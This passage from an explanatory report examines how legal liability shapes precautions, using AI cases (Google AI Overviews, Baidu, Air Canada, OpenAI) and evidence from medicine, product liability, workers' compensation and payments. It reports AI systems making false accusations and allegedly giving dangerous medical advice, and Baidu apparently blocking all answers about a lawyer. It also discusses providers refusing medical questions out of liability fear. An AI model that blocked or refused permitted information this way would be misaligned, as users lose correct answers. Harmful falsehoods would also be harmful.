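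### What the companies changed

Google changed the overview before it lost in court. The publishers sent a warning letter on February 2, 2026. Google replied that it could not handle the complaint at that email address and directed them to an online form. On February 24, it asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, similar searches produced different text, with an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher's shop with the dubious business.

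Google told the court that a revision through machine learning had removed the old text, and argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition. The judges disagreed, because Google had not made a binding promise and its algorithms might produce the same statements again. Google did not tell the court that it had added a check to overviews in general. In June, it told The Decoder that its overviews reflect information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

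**Baidu** apologized only after Li asked the court to enforce its order. Li had received the apology by September 22, 2026. In it, Baidu blamed the early state of the technology and promised better risk controls. That same day, a reporter asked Baidu's AI assistant who Li was, and it replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, though it still answered questions about other lawyers. Li suspects that Baidu has blocked his name. NetEase's report includes no explanation from Baidu.

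If Li is right, Baidu prevents false answers about him by withholding correct ones too. This costs Baidu less than working out which Li Xiaoliang a document refers to, but Li, other people who share his name and anyone looking for them lose access to correct answers. Li has said he may sue again over the missing answers.

**Air Canada** may have withdrawn its chatbot. The news site Ars Technica found no chatbot on the airline's website in the days after the February 2024 decision, though the airline did not confirm removing it.

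**OpenAI** announced a broader change after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company on August 26, 2025. A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a slower reasoning model, for example when its system detected signs of acute distress. The company said it was doing this because reasoning models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

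This system chooses which model will answer and does not test the answer afterward, so it is not a check for hallucinations. But its costs are structured the same way as running a cheap check on every answer and an expensive one on a few doubtful answers. It shows that a large provider will pay for extra computing on selected conversations when it considers the risk serious enough.

Further suits may test whether such safeguards are adequate. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. Their complaints allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

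All these changes came after a complaint, a suit or a ruling, but the timing does not prove that liability caused them. Google's overview had already changed between January 20 and January 26, before the publishers sent their letter, because the system writes new text for each search. When OpenAI announced the routing, it said its work on sensitive conversations was already under way, and it was also facing heavy press coverage of Raine's death. A company can also correct an error after a complaint simply because it hadn't known about the error before.

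Providers also reduce errors for commercial reasons. OpenAI's guess rate fell sharply between two of its 2026 models, and customer demand for more reliable answers could explain the drop as easily as lawsuits could.

A comparison group would help to separate these causes. Researchers could collect AI Overviews about thousands of companies, in German and several other languages, from before and after the Munich judgment, and have people mark the false accusations. If errors fell more in German than in the other languages, liability would be a more plausible cause. The comparison would miss the effect if Google had improved its overviews in all languages at once.

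## What doctors, employers and banks did when liability changed

Studies of medical liability have comparison groups, which the rulings on AI errors lack. American states changed their malpractice laws at different times, and some patients can't sue at all, so researchers could look for differences in care. Workplace researchers could compare states that paid injured workers more with states that paid less. The evidence on banks is weaker because it consists mainly of payment fraud totals from before and after the rules changed.

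### Malpractice reform and heart patients

Doctors are a useful case for studying negligence law because the precaution they take is often an extra test. Like a runtime check, the test costs money, takes time and can raise a false alarm, but the doctor rarely pays for it. In *The Medical Liability System*, Kessler gives the example of a $500 test with a 1% chance of adding a year to the patient's life. The test is worth its price if the patient values a year at $50,000 or more, but health insurance covers most of the bill. If the doctor and patient together paid only $50 (an invented figure), they would order the test even if they valued the year at $5,000.

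Fear of lawsuits makes this worse. Malpractice insurance covers damages but not the time and reputation a doctor loses in a lawsuit, so ordering a test that someone else pays for is a cheap way to avoid one. When doctors take precautions with little medical benefit for this reason, economists call it defensive medicine.

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) studied all elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, whom hospitals treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Some states had passed reforms that directly reduced malpractice awards, such as caps on damages. The table shows the paper's averages in 1991 dollars, before any adjustment for differences between the states.

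| Patients | State's malpractice law | Hospital spending per patient, 1984 | 1990 | Growth | Died within a year, 1984 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | No direct reform | $10,194 | $12,618 | 24% | 40.2% | 35.7% |
| Heart attack | Reform in 1985–87 | $11,304 | $13,186 | 17% | 39.5% | 35.3% |
| Ischemic heart disease (less severe) | No direct reform | $9,439 | $12,083 | 28% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
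| Ischemic heart disease (less severe) | Reform in 1985–87 | $10,527 | $12,300 | 17% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Spending grew more slowly in the reforming states, while deaths fell about as much as elsewhere. After adjusting for differences among patients and states, Kessler and McClellan found that the reforms cut spending by 5% to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications. The extra care that doctors gave under greater liability cost more than $500,000 for each additional heart attack patient who survived a year. Even the low end of the statistical range for that cost was above $100,000.

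This comparison assumes that spending would have grown equally in both groups of states without the reforms. The researchers tested this by examining another reform, shorter deadlines for filing suits, which should not affect these patients because their injuries are apparent immediately. The shorter deadlines had no effect on spending or health, which makes it less likely that other differences between the states explain the comparison's results.

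Later research found smaller and less consistent savings. Avraham and Schanzenbach (2015), in *The impact of tort reform on intensity of treatment*, estimated that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced the cost of treating heart patients by up to 4% in some models, with no increase in deaths. But the caps also made bypass operations more likely when doctors had a choice and the patient had insurance. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* offers an explanation. The threat of a lawsuit can restrain doctors who profit from a risky procedure, so reducing liability may lead to more treatment.

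### Soldiers who cannot sue

Caps reduce liability, but part of the US military's health system removes it altogether. Active-duty patients can't sue for malpractice when active-duty doctors treat them on a base. Family members and retirees treated there can sue, and all patients can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these rules to study hospital care among nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They measured the difference in care between base and civilian hospitals for active-duty patients, then subtracted the difference for patients who could sue in either place, to account for other ways the hospitals might differ. If active-duty patients received 8% less care on base than off it, for example, and the others received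 3% less, the effect of immunity would be the remaining 5 percentage points.

The actual effect was also about 5%. Frakes and Gruber got a similar result from the closure of some base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower among patients who could not sue. The researchers found no evidence that these patients fared worse, but did not consider this conclusive.

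The large effect on testing suggests that liability can strongly affect how often professionals check. But other doctors might react differently, because military doctors are more likely to earn a salary than a fee for each service, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people. Smaller changes in liability have had no consistent effect on testing. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 pieces of evidence, including studies in which tests and scans decreased, increased or did not detectably change after tort reform.

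### Hospital injuries after damage caps

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that reducing liability can harm patients, which suggests that some of the extra care is useful. The study compared changes in hospital safety in five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with changes in control states. It measured safety with indicators from a federal health agency that count preventable events during a hospital stay, such as a surgeon leaving an object inside a patient.

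In an early abstract, which Public Citizen reproduced, Zabinski and Black reported "consistent evidence that patient safety generally falls after the reforms". In the published version, they concluded that certain nonfatal events became more common. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the study found no change in deaths after hospitalization.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the heart studies, which mainly measured deaths and repeat heart attacks. A hospital could become less careful about infections or surgical equipment without a visible change in either. However, one study in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. The reviewers still conclude that caps mostly reduce services without clearly harming patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded their research, and hospitals benefit from lower liability.

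Liability can lead to both useless tests and real safety improvements because the person choosing a precaution doesn't count all its costs and benefits. Suppose a hospital is considering an extra scan and a more thorough equipment count after surgery, and each would prevent the same amount of harm and avoid the same expected liability.

| Precaution | Full cost | Cost to the hospital | Harm prevented | Liability avoided before a cap | Liability avoided after a cap |
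|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra scan | $500 | $10 | $100 | $20 | $8 |
| Equipment count | $15 | $15 | $100 | $20 | $8 |

Before the cap, the hospital takes both precautions because each costs it less than $20. After the cap, it drops both. Dropping the scan saves society $400, while dropping the count costs society $85. A study of total spending would mostly detect the effect of dropping the scan, and a study of surgical accidents would detect the effect of dropping the count.

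The provider of an AI system pays for the computing that runtime checks use, as a hospital pays for equipment counts, so it has less reason than a doctor to order useless checks. But it may not bear all the losses from false alarms. If users lose $1 from each withheld correct answer and the provider loses only 10 cents, greater liability could lead it to withhold too many, or even to have a chatbot refuse every medical question. Doctors do something similar when they avoid risky procedures or patients for fear of a lawsuit, which economists call negative defensive medicine.

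Caps show the effect of changing the price of carelessness, but negligence law also sets a standard of care. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, argue that researchers have studied that standard too little. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the published version found that higher malpractice standards improved several measures of care in areas where quality had been low, but had no detectable effect where it had been high. The economic model of negligence predicts this pattern.

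### Safety patents after the CT radiation scandal

The effect of liability on invention also matters, because a check has to exist before anyone can use it. The best evidence about safety inventions comes from a change in how people saw a risk. In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation during CT scans of the brain. Staff had changed a scanner's settings the year before, so one mistake harmed many patients, much as a faulty AI system can repeat the same error with many users.

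Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied how manufacturers responded to the accidents and the heavy press coverage that followed. They compared patents for controlling or protecting against radiation with patents for other features of the same kinds of device, from 2005 to 2015. After 2010, safety patents rose to about 3.4 a year in each category, roughly 110% more than the 1.6 or so expected from the comparison.

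Manufacturers might have moved researchers from other features to safety, which would exaggerate the difference. Galasso and Luo therefore compared the scanners with other medical devices, such as ultrasound machines and artificial joints. In these comparisons, safety patents still rose by 36% to 87%. Companies that had not made the scanners involved in the accidents, such as Siemens and Philips, also filed more safety patents.

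Some of the new technology was hard to adopt. One method of building the image could cut radiation by up to 90%, but manufacturers had shelved it in the 1970s because it took 45 minutes per image slice instead of 30 seconds. It was still slower on modern computers, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to its images.

Dose alerts were simpler and work much like a runtime check. The software compares a scan's planned dose with a threshold and warns the operator if the dose is higher. The hospital chooses the thresholds and decides during installation whether the machine also blocks the scan, according to AuntMinnie's *MITA unveils radiation dose warning system for CT scanners*. The manufacturers' trade association published a standard for these alerts in October 2010, a year after the scandal.

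Patients also had fewer scans. Among Medicare patients, high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to ordinary X-rays, and by a similar amount relative to procedures without radiation. Hospitals became more likely to replace their CT scanners. These results are consistent with buyers becoming more willing to pay for safety, but they don't measure how many overdoses the new technology prevented or how many diagnoses doctors missed because they ordered fewer scans.

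Liability rules did not change in 2009, so the study doesn't directly test their effect. Liability may still have contributed to the response, because hospitals and doctors buy safer machines partly to avoid lawsuits. Once the overdoses came to light, hospitals could identify the patients and the doses from their records, which isn't possible with many AI errors.

### When liability encourages invention and when it stops it

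Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to show why liability can push invention either way. A company with an old product, O, is deciding how hard to work on a new one, N. Let b be a product's profit before liability, r its probability of injuring someone, and H the expected liability cost of an injury. If x is the probability of success that the company pays for, its best choice is:

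x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H

Suppose the new product would earn 0.20 more than the old one, in the model's units. If it is also 0.05 more likely to injure someone, raising H from 2 to 4 cuts x from 0.10 to zero, and the company abandons it. If it is 0.05 less likely to injure someone, the same rise in H raises x from 0.30 to 0.40. Higher liability would therefore discourage a new AI feature that makes more errors than the old one and encourage a better runtime check.

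Evidence from manufacturing fits the model. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore of large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Companies with higher product liability insurance costs generally spent more on research, but the relationship turned negative only where those costs were very high. This correlation could partly reflect other differences between the companies.

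A user's liability can also create demand for safety products. When states capped malpractice damages, medical device patents fell by 15% on average between 1985 and 2005. They fell most in fields where malpractice claims were most common, although the highest-quality patents did not decline. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits apparently wanted fewer devices that could protect them. This supports the idea that holding lawyers responsible for invented citations can create a market for software that catches those citations.

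But a user's liability can also discourage new technology. Greenberg (2009), in *Medical Malpractice and New Devices*, points out that many states judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do. A doctor who adopts a new device early departs from that custom and may not know how a court would judge a bad result. Greenberg makes a legal argument without data on doctors' choices, and a device maker funded the research. Still, the same uncertainty could deter a professional from relying on a new AI tool.

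The clearest case of liability stopping innovation involved a supplier. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and earned only a few thousand dollars from these implants. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million.

In January 1993 DuPont announced a more restrictive supply policy in a letter to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, by Galasso and Luo, reprints the letter. Other suppliers left the market as well.

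*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, excluding the types of implant involved in the lawsuits. Implant patents fell substantially but the suppliers' own patents for polymers did not, so the harm to innovation appeared among the suppliers' customers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing, making, testing or selling the implants.

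An AI developer could refuse customers, as DuPont did. If a hospital start-up pays $5,000 a year but could expose the developer to millions in legal costs, refusing the start-up is safer than adding a check. The developer might refuse even if it expected to win every suit. Refusal is most likely where the developer earns little from a use and can't tell in advance what care a court will expect.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a 2024 study of medical devices by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits led to fewer new products of the kind involved but also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. It found no effect on other kinds of products and no slowdown in the companies' patenting.

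### Workers' compensation and deaths at work

American workers' compensation is much closer to strict liability. An employer's insurance pays for an injury at work no matter who was careless, and the employee generally gives up the right to sue the employer. State formulas set the payments, which usually cover medical costs and part of lost wages. Large employers with many claims pay higher premiums, so they save money by preventing accidents. Small employers' premiums depend more on the average for their industry.

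Moore and Viscusi's *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989) used differences in benefits among states to estimate how workers' compensation affected workplace deaths. It concluded that death rates would have been more than a fifth higher without the program. Moore and Viscusi later put the figure as high as a third.

Their estimate requires a large extrapolation because every state had a program, so they could compare only higher benefits with lower ones. States with generous benefits may also have protected workers in other ways. But deaths are a better measure of safety than injuries, because higher benefits encourage workers to report more injuries and stay home longer, which can make workplaces look more dangerous even as they become safer. An AI provider that paid automatically for hallucinations would have the same problem if it measured its error rate by counting claims.

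Earlier history is less favorable to strict liability. The economic historian Price Fishback found that coal-mining deaths rose when workers' compensation first replaced negligence liability in the early twentieth century. Miners often worked out of sight of a supervisor and controlled much of their own safety. Better compensation may have given them less reason to be careful, and employers may have found it cheaper to pay claims than to supervise the miners. Professional users of AI are in a similar position, since a provider can't easily see whether a lawyer has read the cases in a brief.

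### Chip cards and fraud that moved online

Payment systems resemble runtime checks more closely, because software tests every transaction. A chip card produces a new code for each purchase, which the issuing bank can verify. The data on a magnetic stripe doesn't change, so a criminal can copy it onto a counterfeit card.

In October 2015 the major American card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud in stores. Until then, the issuing bank usually bore the loss. Under the new rule, the merchant's side bore it if the card had a chip and the merchant's terminal couldn't read chips. If the merchant had a chip terminal, the loss generally stayed with the issuer. The networks made this change through their own contracts, so it required no new law or court ruling on what reasonable care meant.

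Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip terminals fell by about three-quarters in the first two years. But these merchants chose when to upgrade, and chip terminals don't protect online purchases. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) covers both in-person and online card fraud.

| Card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
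| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +6% |

In-person fraud fell by $770 million while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Some criminals probably moved online when counterfeiting became harder, but online shopping was also growing and would have increased remote fraud anyway. Without a comparison group, the figures can't separate the two causes.

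The rule also let each merchant decide whether a terminal was worth buying. For example, if a terminal cost $500, an electronics store that would otherwise lose $2,000 a year to counterfeit cards would recover the cost within months, but a café that would lose $20 a year might never buy one. The networks gave gas stations until April 2021 because chip readers at the pump were expensive to install. An AI check that needs a costly database could spread as unevenly among deployers, even if each use is nearly free.

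### Refunds for British scam victims

A chip can't stop criminals from persuading customers to send money themselves, for example by posing as a builder or the police. In October 2024 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims of such scams. The rule applied to domestic transfers and covered up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank normally had to pay within five business days, and could then recover half from the bank that received the money. Banks could deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who had been grossly negligent, but neither exception applied to vulnerable customers.

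The regulator split the cost because both banks can prevent a scam. The sending bank knows the customer's usual payments and can question an odd one. The receiving bank holds the criminal's account, and may notice money from strangers arriving in a new account and leaving within minutes.

Splitting the cost gives both banks a reason to check, but a weaker one than bearing all of it would. Suppose a receiving bank could spend £500 on a better check that would prevent £800 of losses. It would save only £400 itself, so it wouldn't buy the check. If it had to pay the full amount, it would buy the check, but the sending bank would then have no financial reason to question the payment. A developer and a deployer who shared the cost of hallucinations equally would have the same problem, unless they could agree by contract on who runs which check.

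Early figures don't show a clear fall in losses. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported losses of £451 million from these scams in 2024, down from £460 million in 2023, while the number of cases fell by a fifth. The new rule covered less than three months of 2024, so it can't account for much of either change. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again but losses were about 12% higher than a year earlier. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show whether losses would have risen more under the old arrangements.

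Fraud totals also leave out the harm from false alarms. In the same month as the reimbursement rule, the law changed to let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer. A hold can give a victim time to recognize the scam, but it can also delay an honest customer's deposit on a house. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments, of which 100 are scams worth £2,000 each. If the holds stop every scam, they prevent £200,000 of losses and delay 900 genuine payments. The holds are worthwhile if each delay costs the customer less than about £222. A bank that has to refund scams but not compensate customers for delays will tend to hold too many payments.

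### How closely AI answers resemble payments

Automatic checks are practical for AI services for the same reasons they are for payments. The provider can run the same check on every answer, record the result and adjust the threshold. It also has to weigh missed errors against false alarms, and errors can persist where the check doesn't apply. A legal research service that verified every case name because it was liable for invented ones might still misstate what real cases decided. A regulator that counted only invented cases would see an improvement even if total harm had hardly changed.

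Losses from AI hallucinations are much harder to trace than losses from payment fraud. A bank statement shows the amount and date of a fraudulent payment, and the payment system identifies both banks. A client who loses a lawsuit after faulty AI legal research may never learn about the error, and a court would have to estimate how the case would otherwise have gone. Hallucinations are more like medical errors in this respect. Kessler reports that only one in 15 patients injured by negligence receives compensation.

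Reimbursement is also simpler when the harm is a sum of money. A bank can refund a stolen £500, but there is no obvious amount of compensation for a wrong drug dose or a false accusation. A bank can also verify a card chip's code almost with certainty, and most hallucinations have no equivalent test. Multi-sample checks only estimate the chance of an error, so a rule that shifted liability to anyone who didn't run them would protect users less than the chip rule protected card issuers.

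Like payments, some AI errors leave a clear record and cause a loss that is easy to measure. When an airline's chatbot misquotes a refund, the conversation is on record, the airline's own rules contain the right answer, and the loss is usually the difference between two fares. A fixed reimbursement rule could work in such cases without a court having to judge the airline's software. For medical or legal advice, the evidence from malpractice is a better guide, and it suggests that professionals under pressure may buy checks that do little good.
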